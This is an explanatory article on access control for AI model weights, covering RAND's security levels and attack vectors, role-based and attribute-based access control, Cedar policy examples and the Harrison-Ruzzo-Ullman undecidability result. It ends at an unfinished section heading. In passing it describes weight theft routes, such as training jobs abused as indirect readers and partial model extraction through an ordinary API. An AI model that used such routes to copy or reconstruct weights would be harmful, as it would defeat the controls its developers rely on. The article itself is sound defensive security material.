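# Access control for AI model weights and infrastructure: roles, attributes, zero trust and audit

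## What does access control protect in an AI laboratory, and from whom?

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may read, change or use information, and keeps everyone else out. Much of its vocabulary still comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. They imagined an airline whose booking agents may make and cancel reservations but may not print a list of them.

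AI developers have the same problem, but unusually, most of the value of their work ends up in a single set of files. Those files hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit a huge body of text or images. After training, the weights are just data, and any server with enough of the right chips can load them into memory and run the model.

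*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

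### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

Most customers of a closed model never have access to its weights. They send inputs through a web page or a programming interface (an API) and receive outputs, according to the US telecommunications agency NTIA. The developer can therefore refuse a request, close an account or fix a fault for all users at once.

None of those controls work against someone who holds a copy of the weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI systems, pointed out that whoever has the weights can also remove the safety training. After a breach, a company can change its passwords to make the stolen ones useless, but it cannot change the weights a thief already has. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern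 a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

### Where the copies sit

The worked examples from here on use an invented laboratory with 600 staff and one model of a trillion parameters, which takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief would not need to copy all of it. RAND warns that models still perform decently when each parameter is reduced to four bits, which would shrink the model to 500 gigabytes. RAND also cautions that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous, which would reduce the theft to 125 gigabytes, though this is not a measured result.

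The laboratory also has many copies of the weights. The training cluster saves checkpoints, snapshots of the weights from which a crashed run can resume. If the laboratory keeps 20, it is storing 40 terabytes of nearly finished models. Every group of inference servers, the machines that answer users, loads a full copy, and researchers work on others. Some of these machines are in a cloud partner's data centre. There are also backups.

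RAND treats stray copies of model weights as a separate attack route. These include checkpoints left over from training and "temporary" copies that a researcher made and forgot. Outside AI, attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure test environment, and a stolen laptop belonging to an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal records of 17.5 million people. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops. Permissions apply to a particular copy rather than to the model, so even a perfect rule on the main store doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere.

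### The other things worth stealing or breaking

Training data matters, but a laboratory often scrapes it from public sources or buys it, and so never had exclusive control of it. Source code and know-how are harder to protect. Thiergart observes that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which lists 44 ways of stealing such knowledge, adds that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass it on. Access control protects large files that few people need much better than it protects an idea that 200 colleagues must understand to do their jobs.

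Some assets give access to others. Administrator rights on the computing cluster allow someone to start programs on it and change what those programs can access. Encryption keys can be used to decrypt the weights. Signing keys are used to authenticate software or identities, so a thief can use one to create valid credentials. In an attack on Microsoft's Outlook that RAND describes, intruders used one stolen key to forge login tokens and read the accounts of dozens of organisations.

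The public interface also needs protection, even though it is meant for outsiders, because each answer reveals a little about the weights behind it. Researchers have used ordinary API access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, and a rival can train an imitation on a large enough collection of answers. Experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

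Access control also protects against harms other than theft. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished unauthorised release of information from unauthorised modification and from denial of use, and the same permissions affect all three. For example, an intruder who can write to the weight files can sabotage the model without reading them.

### One request, from start to finish

A principal is anything that can request access. The laboratory's principals include researchers, cluster administrators, inference engineers who keep the model running for users, the cloud partner's operators, and customers. Many principals are software, such as automated jobs that train and serve the model, and AI agents that write code and run experiments on a researcher's behalf. Thiergart argues that a developer should treat such systems as a new type of insider.

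Suppose an inference engineer wants to open a weight file that a server has flagged as corrupt. She must first authenticate, or prove who she is, by touching a hardware security key, a small device whose proof of identity a fake login page cannot easily capture. RAND recommends such keys for all sensitive work, with a new touch required after a short period, such as 60 seconds. The system has now identified her but has not yet permitted her to do anything.

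Her request now goes to the decision point, the component that determines whether this principal may perform this action on this file. This step is called authorisation. The decision point refuses the request if no rule grants access. Saltzer and Schroeder had a practical reason for making refusal the default. A mistake in a list of permissions locks out a legitimate user, who complains to an administrator and gets it fixed, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets an intruder in without anyone complaining.

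The enforcement point, here the storage server, then releases the file or blocks the request. It protects the file only if every request goes through it. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the engineer changed teams this morning, a result saved yesterday is wrong.

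Finally, the system records in an audit log who asked for which file, what they wanted to do with it, when they asked, and the result. The log should include refused requests too. RAND wants these records kept in a store that accepts new entries but no edits, so that intruders cannot hide what they did.

The engineer now has a readable copy of part of the model, and none of the controls described above govern what she does with it. Saltzer and Schroeder called control after release "putting strings on information" and found the mechanisms for it rare and incomplete. RAND prefers to avoid the situation by denying even authorised staff direct read access and giving them only software that makes copying hard. It concedes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals, don't meet this requirement because they need the full weights.

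### Least privilege, separation of duties and the access matrix

Two principles govern how much access a laboratory should grant. The first, least privilege, means that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. This limits the damage from both mistakes and malice, and shortens the list of people and programs to investigate after an incident. The engineer in the example should have been able to read one file for an hour, and probably should not have had permanent access to all of them.

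Separation of duties divides a dangerous task so that nobody can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder described a technical version, a lock that needs two keys held by different people, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons as examples. Laboratories commonly use two-party authorisation, in which two authorised people must approve an action such as copying the full weights to a new data centre. Bribing one employee is then not enough, though bribing two might be.

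An access matrix is a table of the resulting permissions, with a row for each principal and a column for each resource. A much simplified one for the laboratory might look like this.

| Principal | Weight files | Training data | Source code | Encryption keys | Cluster settings | Public interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | none | read | read, write | none | none | query |
| Inference engineers | read | none | read, write | use | none | query |
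| Cluster administrators | none | none | read | none | read, change | query |
| Cloud operators | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| Training job | read, write | read | run | use | none | none |
| Serving job | read | none | run | use | none | answer |
| AI coding agent | none | none | read, propose | none | none | query |
| Customers | none | none | none | none | none | query |

("Use" of a key means that a key management system decrypts on the principal's behalf and never hands the key over.)

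A column of the table, stored with the resource, is an access control list, which shows everyone who may open a given file. A row, held by the principal as a set of unforgeable tickets, is a list of capabilities, which shows everything a given program may open. Real systems store one or the other because the full table is too large to maintain by hand. With 600 staff, 1,400 running programs and 10,000 files and services, the laboratory would have 20 million cells, nearly all of them empty. Most practical methods of access control compress the table by merging similar rows into roles or by calculating each cell from a rule.

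The table can also understate access. Cluster administrators have "none" under weight files, yet they can change cluster settings that may determine who reads the weights. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever reach a file, one must check whether he has access, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. The cloud operators' row is also empty, but they have physical access to the machines that hold the decrypted weights in memory.

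### Thirty-eight ways in

The common vocabulary for describing attackers comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several of them reported cases that are not public. In the table below, the first two columns are RAND's, and the third is a judgement about how far access control helps.

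| Category | Vectors | What access control contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Does not prevent the break-in; limits what the code can reach |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Much: strong authentication, and few permissions per credential |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Much, if the system guards its own keys, code and settings |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Nothing on a copy or login route that the rules omit |
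| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Some: limits who may query and how much |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (wiretaps, leaked signals) | 3 | Little |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Little without guards, locks and tamper-resistant hardware |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Some: limits what suppliers and their software can reach |
| Human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted staff) | 5 | Much against one recruited employee; little where management approves the access |

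Access control protects most directly against stolen credentials, attempts to subvert the permission system, and insiders who misuse access the organisation granted them. Strong access control does not make up for weak defences against other categories of attack, since each can be an independent path to the weights. A laboratory can also undermine its own defences through the permissions it grants. Experts told RAND of well-defended systems in which someone in operations or the legal department held "break glass" access, an emergency permission that sometimes covered every relevant encryption key.

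### The attacker behind each security level

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill before it compiled the attack vectors. Experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 to 5. There are five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each includes the measures of the levels below it. A defence against a vector first appears at the lowest level whose attacker class scored above 1 for that vector.

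| Level | Attacker that the system can likely stop | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed institutions | Intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
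| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

The scores are rounded expert opinion, and RAND says they are not mathematical averages. The experts agreed well about the three weaker classes of attacker but poorly about the two strongest. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would be sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. It offered the levels for calibration, not as a standard, but others have since built on the scale, and a draft standard for SL5 now exists.

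For access control, the important boundary is between SL2 and SL3. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A laboratory can therefore fully meet SL2 and still have little to stop one of its own engineers from stealing the weights. At SL3, RAND starts to limit how many people have access: at most 100 through an interface that limits output, 50 directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can copy the weights. In the invented laboratory, those 20 would be one employee in thirty. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut that large was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the harm to research.

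## How does role-based access control decide who may reach the weights?

To let no more than 20 people copy the weights, a laboratory has to know who they are and why each has access. In role-based access control (RBAC), administrators attach permissions to job-based roles, such as "inference engineer", and people get those permissions by becoming members of a role. In pure RBAC, nobody receives a permission directly.

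*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed granting access by role as an alternative to discretionary access control, in which whoever controls a file decides who else may open it. The paper argued that in many companies and civilian agencies, the organisation owns the information and employees only use it. A doctor, for example, may prescribe medicine but cannot pass that power on to a nurse. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose training run produces a checkpoint should not be able to share it with a friend on another team just because she is listed as the file's owner.

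Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) developed the idea into a family of mathematical models in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. A merged version became an American national standard on 11 February 2004, according to NIST.

### The model and its decision rule

What most people now mean by RBAC comes from *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001). The model starts from sets of users, roles and permissions. A permission is an operation paired with an object, such as (read, production weights). The user assignment (UA) relation lists which users belong to which roles, and the permission assignment (PA) relation lists which permissions belong to which roles. Both are many-to-many, so an engineer can have several roles and several roles can share a permission.

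A user works in a session, and in each session she activates some or all of her roles. The decision rule is then short:

```
allow(s, op, obj)  ⇔  some role r in active(s) has ((op, obj), r) ∈ PA
active(s)  ⊆  { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }
```

The decision point allows an operation in session *s* exactly when at least one role active in that session permits it. Users can activate only roles they belong to.

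Ferraiolo and Kuhn's original rule was that a user may act *only if* her active role permits it, which leaves room for further conditions. In their example, a trainee supervisor holds the supervisor role but may do only some of what supervisors do. The 2001 rule changes this to "if and only if", so the time of day or the state of the engineer's laptop can't affect the result unless the laboratory extends the model.

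In the 1992 paper, a role's permissions are transactions, meaning programs already tied to particular data. A bank teller and an accounting supervisor may need the same read and write access to the same files, but the teller runs a deposit program and the supervisor runs a correction program. This suits model weights rather well, because "deploy version 7" can be a permission to run one program, and the person who runs it never needs to open a weight file.

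### Six roles in the laboratory

The 1996 and 2001 papers both define a user as a human being for simplicity, but note that the concept could extend to machines and autonomous agents. The laboratory needs that extension because software does most of the reading of weights. The laboratory's six roles might look like this.

| Role | Members | Read | Write | Deploy | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
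| Researcher | 200 people | no | no | no | no |
| Inference engineer | 15 people | yes | no | no | no |
| Release manager | 6 people | no | no | yes | no |
| Storage custodian | 3 people | no | no | no | yes |
| Training job | programs | yes | yes | no | no |
| Serving job | programs | yes | no | no | no |

An inference engineer needs to inspect a corrupt weight file. She has two roles, researcher and inference engineer, and opens a session with only the inference engineer role active. When she asks to read the file, the decision point finds (read, production weights) among that role's permissions and allows the request.

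She confirms that the file is damaged and tries to delete it. Only the storage custodian role includes the permission (delete, production weights). That role isn't active in her session, and she can't activate it because UA doesn't list her as a member. The decision point denies the request, so she has to ask one of the three custodians.

If she had activated only the researcher role, the decision point would have refused her first request too. Sessions let her keep the powerful role switched off for most of the day, which limits what a mistake or a malicious program can do. But Sandhu and colleagues leave activation to the user's discretion in their basic model, so malware that controls her computer could activate the role itself unless the laboratory demands fresh proof, such as another touch of her security key.

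### Role hierarchies

Many permissions are common to large groups, so administrators use role hierarchies to avoid entering them again for every role. A senior role inherits all the permissions of its junior roles, and its members also count as members of those junior roles. The hierarchy is a partial order, so inheritance passes through any number of levels, and two different roles can't inherit from each other.

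Copying the organisation chart into the role hierarchy would be a mistake here, because senior roles inherit the permissions of the roles below them. Suppose ten directors hold a role above inference engineer. They would inherit read access to the weights, raising the number of human readers from 15 to 25, past the SL3 limit of 20, even though nobody had decided that directors need the weight files.

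Sandhu and colleagues addressed this with private roles. The laboratory creates a role such as "inference engineer (weights)", which inherits the permissions of the ordinary inference engineer role and adds read access to the weights, and assigns the 15 engineers to it. The directors' role inherits only from the ordinary role, so directors can see the team's dashboards and code but not the weights.

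### Separation of duties

RBAC supports two kinds of limit on combining roles. Static separation of duty restricts which roles a person may hold at all. Administrators specify a set of roles and a number *n*, and no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a company with four purchasing roles, of which nobody may hold three or more. The laboratory could use the set {inference engineer, release manager, storage custodian} with *n* = 2, so that no employee can both deploy an altered model and delete the original.

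In a role hierarchy, members of a "head of operations" role above both release manager and storage custodian would inherit the forbidden combination. The 2001 proposal therefore counts inherited roles as well as assigned ones, but Sandhu and colleagues thought it might sometimes be acceptable for a senior role to violate the constraint in this way.

Dynamic separation of duty lets someone hold conflicting roles but not use them together. Like static separation of duty, it specifies a set of roles and a number *n*, and no session may have *n* or more of those roles active. A cashier who is also a cashier supervisor must close her drawer and drop the cashier role before she can approve corrections to that drawer. However, the formal definition applies to each session separately, so an employee with two sessions open could have one role active in each unless the product also checks across sessions.

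Neither limit provides two-party authorisation. Ferraiolo and Kuhn described a rule that lets an employee initiate and authorise payments, but never authorise one she initiated. To enforce it, the system must record who initiated each payment. A laboratory that wants a second person to approve every request to copy the weights likewise needs a record of who made the request, which the standard model of roles doesn't include. Sandhu and colleagues point out that both kinds of limit also fail if one person has two accounts.

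### The same idea in cloud storage and Kubernetes

A RAND list of controls for AI developers includes both role-based restrictions on model weights and a central inventory of production models. In practice, administrators set these restrictions in the permission systems of a cloud provider and of the software that runs the cluster.

In Google Cloud, a role is a named list of permissions, and a binding grants that role to principals on a resource, such as a storage bucket. The predefined Storage Object Viewer role lets them list and read files. Storage Object Creator lets them add files but not read, replace or delete any, which would suit a job that saves checkpoints and never loads one. If an administrator grants Storage Object Viewer on a whole project instead of one bucket, the recipient can read the files in every bucket in the project, including buckets created later.

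Amazon uses the word "role" slightly differently in its cloud, to mean an identity with its own permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time.

Kubernetes is open-source software that many companies use to run programs across a cluster. A Kubernetes Role lists verbs, such as get, create and delete, and the types of resource they apply to, such as pods (running programs) and secrets (stored passwords and keys). A RoleBinding gives that Role to people or programs within one namespace, a partition of the cluster. These rules can only add permissions.

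In Kubernetes, model weights usually sit in storage that pods attach when they start. Kubernetes roles determine who can start a pod with that storage attached, but they have no specific permission for reading weights, so an administrator who searches the roles for mentions of weights may find nothing.

### Permission to start a job can be permission to read

According to the table above, none of the 200 researchers can read the weights. But suppose researchers may start training jobs and choose the code those jobs run. Training jobs can read the weights, so a researcher can write one that saves a copy of them in her own folder. Every check succeeds, because the job is allowed to read the weights and the researcher is allowed to start the job.

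Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) described this pattern in *Protection in Operating Systems*. In their example of "indirect" access, one subject (an active principal, such as a running program) reads a file through another subject that holds the read right. The permission table doesn't change, so a snapshot of it doesn't show that the first subject had access.

In Kubernetes, a user who can create pods in a namespace can generally run them under any service account there and attach the namespace's secrets and storage. An administrator who thinks of "create pods" as permission to use some computing time may therefore grant more access than intended.

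Permission to edit roles is even more powerful. Someone who can change UA can make herself an inference engineer, and someone who can change PA can add read access to the researcher role. Sandhu and colleagues recommended separate administrative roles, each limited to a defined part of the hierarchy. If the laboratory also bars administrators from holding ordinary roles, they can manage permissions but not use them, though they could still grant access to an accomplice. As a partial defence, Kubernetes by default stops users from creating a role with permissions they don't already hold.

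Up to 226 people at the laboratory have some path to the weights: 15 direct readers, 200 researchers who can start training jobs, 6 release managers who might deploy a server with altered code, and 5 role administrators. The laboratory can close most of these paths by running researchers' own code under an identity that has no access to the production weights, and by reserving the training identity for code that a second person has reviewed. These measures slow each experiment, and some researchers will have good reasons to want the full weights.

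### Can a program find every indirect path?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a model in which commands change an access matrix, and proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a right could leak. Each command tests whether certain rights are present, then performs a fixed series of steps, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. A right leaks if some command enters it in a cell that didn't contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from today's matrix, leads to a leak.

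Their proof uses these commands to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's tape, and the rights in the matrix record the tape's symbols and the machine's position and current state. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question would therefore also determine whether an arbitrary program ever reaches its final state. Mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do that, so the safety question is undecidable.

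Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, proved the same for the question a security team would ask, whether a specific subject can ever get a specific right to a specific object. They also corrected a mistake in another of the 1976 paper's proofs, which had wrongly assumed that commands that delete things could be ignored.

It's easy to read too much into the theorem. It rules out one method that works for every possible system, and Harrison and colleagues stressed that people can still prove individual systems safe. Restricting the model helps too, though it depends on the restriction:

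- If commands can only add things and never remove them, safety is still undecidable, as Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides, notes.
- If each command performs a single step, safety is decidable. Harrison and colleagues called such systems "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps.
- If no command can create new subjects or objects, safety is decidable, but the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case.
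- Jones, Lipton and Snyder designed a specific system in 1976 in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the system, according to the textbook chapter O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*.

The laboratory can get a useful answer by giving up some generality. Harrison and colleagues suggested removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question, since otherwise the answer is always that an owner could give the right away. If the laboratory excludes the role administrators and treats the roles as fixed, a program can draw an arrow from each principal to any other it can start, control or impersonate, then follow the arrows from each employee to see who can reach the weights. This is quick even with thousands of principals, but someone has to know which permissions count as arrows, including less obvious ones such as "create pods".

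### Role explosion

Roles work best when the number of jobs is small compared with the number of people. Suppose the laboratory has grown to 5 teams, 4 models, 3 environments (development, testing and production) and 3 operations (read, write and deploy), and wants a separate role for every combination:

5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 roles

With 600 staff, that is one role for every three or four people. A fifth model would add 45 roles. Dividing the current system between two regions would instead double its 180 roles to 360. Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1996 that large systems can have hundreds or thousands of roles and called managing them a formidable task.

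Some of the 180 roles are avoidable. "Read model A in production" is the same permission whichever team you're on, so splitting roles across the 5 teams is only useful if each team has its own files or its own manager who decides on membership. Without the split by team, 36 roles remain. Many combinations will also have no members. A hierarchy can bundle roles so that a new engineer joins one role and inherits ten, but somebody still has to maintain the ten.

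The decision rule grants access only when a single role contains the whole permission, so a laboratory can't avoid role explosion by defining a separate role for each team, model, environment and operation, even though that would take only 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 15 roles. An engineer could hold "model A", "testing" and "read", but each role only adds permissions, and the rule can't require several roles at once. Combining the roles would also grant too much access. An engineer who needed to read model A in production and write model B in testing would hold the roles for both models, both environments and both operations, so she could also write model A in production. Rules about attributes can require several conditions together, which is why the usual remedy for role explosion is to add some.

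### Permissions left over after a job change

Ferraiolo and Kuhn considered easy administration one of the great virtues of roles. When someone joins, an administrator adds her to a role. The administrator replaces that role with a new one when she changes jobs and removes all her roles when she leaves. Without roles, somebody would have to find and revoke each old permission individually.

But adding a user to a role and removing one are separate commands, and the access control model doesn't require an administrator who runs one to run the other. An engineer will complain about a missing role but not about a leftover one. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same asymmetry as their reason for refusing access by default. If four of the 15 inference engineers move to other teams each year and are replaced, but nobody removes the old memberships, then after two years 23 people can read the weights,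 and eight of them no longer have any reason to.

Even when an administrator promptly removes someone from a role, her access may not end at once. Ferraiolo and colleagues allow a product to end her open sessions, switch off the role within them, or wait for them to finish. If the product waits, she can keep using the role's permissions until her session ends. Access can also persist after an administrator deletes a link in the role hierarchy. If role A inherited from role C through role B, a product may cut the link from A to B and still preserve A's inheritance from C.

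It can also be hard to find out who has access. Under the 2001 proposal, every RBAC product must be able to list the members of a role and the roles of a user. Listing the permissions of a role is optional, because many well-accepted systems couldn't do it. Sandhu and colleagues had described the same problem with Unix groups, where finding a group's members is quick but finding everything the group can open may require searching the entire file system. The laboratory needs that harder search for the weights, because it has to start from the file and work back to the people.

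Periodic access reviews can catch some leftover permissions, and comparing granted permissions with the ones people actually use can catch more. But a rarely used permission isn't necessarily excessive. The storage custodians may delete weights only twice a year and still need to be able to. Much of the published data on unused cloud permissions comes from companies that sell tools for removing them and describes those companies' own customers, so it is weak evidence about how much excess access an AI laboratory has. The laboratory would do better to measure this itself.

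## When do rules about attributes work better than roles?

Under the role table above, any of the 15 inference engineers can read the weights at three in the morning, from an unpatched laptop and without giving a reason, because the decision point checks only whether the right role is active. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can also check the hour, the laptop and the reason. The usual definition comes from a NIST guide for US federal agencies, *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). It defines ABAC as a method that grants or denies each request according to attributes of the subject and the object, conditions in the environment, and a set of policies about them.

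An attribute is a name paired with a value, such as "vetting level: 3". The subject is the principal making the request, and its attributes might include job, training, vetting and nationality (a June 2026 order about customers of AI models depended on nationality). An object, such as a weight file, might have an owner and a sensitivity. Environment conditions, such as the time or the current threat level, belong to neither the subject nor the object. Nobody assigns them, so the system has to detect them. The remaining input is the action, which has only a value in NIST's scheme, such as "load" or "delete", though the policy language XACML gives attributes to actions too.

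Hu and colleagues treat RBAC as, in some ways, a special case of ABAC, because a role is one more attribute of a subject. But an ABAC rule can require many attributes at once and compare the subject's attributes with the object's. In their example, a hospital lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. When the hospital hires another cardiology nurse practitioner, she gets access once someone enters her job and department, and nobody has to edit the rule or the patients' records.

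### A policy for loading the 2-terabyte model

ABAC divides the work among four functions. Two are the familiar decision point and enforcement point. The third is the policy administration point, where security staff write, test and store the rules, and the fourth is the policy information point, which fetches attributes from databases. A laboratory can run all four on one machine or spread them over many. If it spreads them, they have to authenticate each other, because an intruder posing as the information point could supply false attributes.

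*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presented an open-source language for writing such rules. Amazon Web Services uses the language in its own products. In Cedar, the laboratory's rule for loading a model might look like this.

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"inference-engineer",             // job function
  action == Action::"load",
  resource in Store::"weights"
)
when {
  context.now < principal.vettedUntil &&               // current vetting
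  context.device.managed && context.device.patched &&  // device state
  resource.sensitivity <= principal.vettingLevel &&    // model sensitivity
  context.ticket.holder == principal &&                // approved purpose
  context.ticket.model == resource &&
  resource.purposes.contains(context.ticket.purpose) &&
  resource.destinations.contains(context.destination) && // destination
  context.ticket.opens <= context.now &&               // time window
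  context.now < context.ticket.closes
};
```

The part before `when` limits the rule to certain principals, actions and resources. The conditions after it are joined by `&&` ("and"), so the rule grants access only if all of them are true. `context` holds facts about the request. The ticket records a second person's approval for one engineer to use one model for one purpose during a set period. A stricter rule could also require attestation, a statement signed by the destination server's hardware about the software the server has loaded.

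Two inference engineers, Mara and Tom, make three requests on the same Tuesday.

| Test | Mara, 14:00 | Mara, 15:00 | Tom, 15:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job function | inference engineer | inference engineer | inference engineer |
| Vetting | valid to December | valid to December | valid to December, according to a copy made at midnight |
| Device | managed, patched | managed, patched | managed, patched |
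| Sensitivity 3 | vetted to level 3 | vetted to level 3 | vetted to level 3 |
| Purpose | fault diagnosis | fault diagnosis | fault diagnosis |
| Destination | debugging servers | research cluster: **not on the list** | debugging servers |
| Time window | 13:00 to 17:00 | 13:00 to 17:00 | 13:00 to 17:00 |
| Decision | allow | deny | allow, **wrongly** |

Mara's first load passes every test. An hour later she tries to load the same model onto the research cluster, where a colleague has offered to help. Her role, laptop and ticket still pass, but the cluster isn't one of the model's approved destinations, so the request is denied. Under the role table, she could have read the weights and copied them to the cluster.

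The laboratory's security team withdrew Tom's vetting at 09:00 that day. The information point uses a copy of the vetting database that it refreshes at midnight, so at 15:30 it still supplies the old date, and Tom gets the model even though nothing has malfunctioned. The rule checks his vetting only at the start of the download, which takes about 27 minutes for 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit link.

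### How fresh does an attribute need to be?

Copying attributes locally makes access decisions faster and allows them to continue when the network is down. Hu and colleagues give the example of a ship, which can download its crew's attributes before departure because the crew will hardly change at sea. They also warn that refreshing attributes less often reduces security. A withdrawn permission can remain in effect for up to 24 hours if attributes are refreshed nightly, or up to five minutes if they are refreshed every five minutes.

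For the weights, the laboratory should check a person's vetting in the source database every time they load a model. Even a one-second delay is trivial beside a 27-minute transfer, and engineers load whole models far less often than they open ordinary files. A fresh lookup doesn't help, though, if the security team decides on Monday to withdraw someone's vetting but doesn't update the database until Wednesday. Until then, the database and every copy of it will still list that person as vetted.

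### From 180 roles to three rules

As written, the rule above replaces 12 of the laboratory's 180 roles, the ones that would let a single team read four models in three environments. The rule takes the model from the ticket and the environment from the destination, so role names don't need to include either. If administrators change its first line to name a group that covers the eligible members of all five teams, it replaces all 60 roles for reading. Two similar rules, for writing and deploying, replace the other 120. Adding a fifth model then requires one new entry listing its sensitivity, purposes and destinations, instead of 45 new roles.

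The choice of attributes matters. Suppose Mara's record listed the models, environments and operations she works with. A rule that checked her request against each list would let her perform any listed operation on any listed model in any listed environment, just as separate roles for each model, environment and operation would. The ticket avoids this by tying one person to one model and one purpose, but somebody has to approve the tickets. If each of the 15 engineers loads a model twice a week, that is 30 approvals a week.

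The laboratory now has fewer roles but more data to maintain. Each of its 600 employees has two vetting values, which makes 1,200 entries, and an error in any of them can wrongly grant or deny access to the weights.

### Who vouches for an attribute?

With an access control list, a file's owner decides who can open it, but an ABAC decision depends on trusting several parties, including whoever writes the policies and whoever issues each attribute, as Hu and colleagues point out. The security team confirms Tom's vetting, device-management software reports his laptop's status, the model's owner sets its sensitivity, and the approver signs off on his ticket. Anyone who can edit one of those records can change who may load the model, even if they don't work in security. When the laboratory counts the people with a path to the weights, as it did for its roles, it now has to include those who can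 edit the vetting database.

Some attributes are reliable only if the person requesting access is honest. If Tom can type in his own purpose, he can pass the purpose test by lying. The NIST guide advises that nobody should be able to change their own clearance or relabel a file to gain access to it. By the same reasoning, the storage server should observe where the data is going rather than trust the destination Tom's software reports.

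Signatures can reveal tampering. The guide describes cryptographic binding, in which a system computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each of an object's attributes and signs the collection. If someone later lowers a model's sensitivity from 3 to 1, the signature no longer matches. But a signature only proves who issued a value and that it hasn't changed since, so Tom's vetting record could have a valid signature from January and still be out of date. Rules can also test metaattributes, the guide's term for facts about an attribute, such as when somebody last confirmed it. The laboratory could refuse any vetting value that the security team's system hadn't confirmed within the past hour.

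### Missing attributes and conflicting rules

If a new contractor's record has no `vettedUntil` date, Cedar can't evaluate the permit rule for him, so it ignores that rule. No other rule permits the load, so Cedar denies it by default, as intended.

A missing attribute can have the opposite effect on a rule that forbids something. The security team might add this one.

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"load", resource)
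when { principal.suspended };
```

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. If a suspended engineer's record lacks the `suspended` attribute, Cedar ignores the rule forbidding suspended engineers to load the weights, and the permit rule alone decides. A safer rule forbids loading `unless { principal has suspended && !principal.suspended }`, which blocks access when the attribute is missing.

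Cedar's validator can catch rules that would fail because of a missing attribute before anyone uses them. Administrators supply a schema that lists the attributes of each kind of principal and resource and marks the optional ones. The validator rejects any rule that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. This guarantee covers only data that fits the schema. If the schema lists `suspended` as required but the personnel system omits it, a rule that denies access to suspended users can still fail.

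Rules can also contradict each other. The NIST guide leaves the resolution of conflicts to a metapolicy, a policy about policies, and XACML offers several combining algorithms. Cedar has one fixed method: it allows a request if at least one permit rule is satisfied and no forbid rule is, regardless of their order. This is easy to understand but makes exceptions awkward. If the laboratory forbids all loads during a release freeze, adding a permit rule for an engineer repairing an outage won't override the ban. Somebody has to write the exception into the forbid rule.

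Permit rules are also additive. If another team later writes a looser permit for "evaluation", an engineer who fails a test in the stricter rule may still get the model under the looser one.

### Why "who can read this file?" becomes harder

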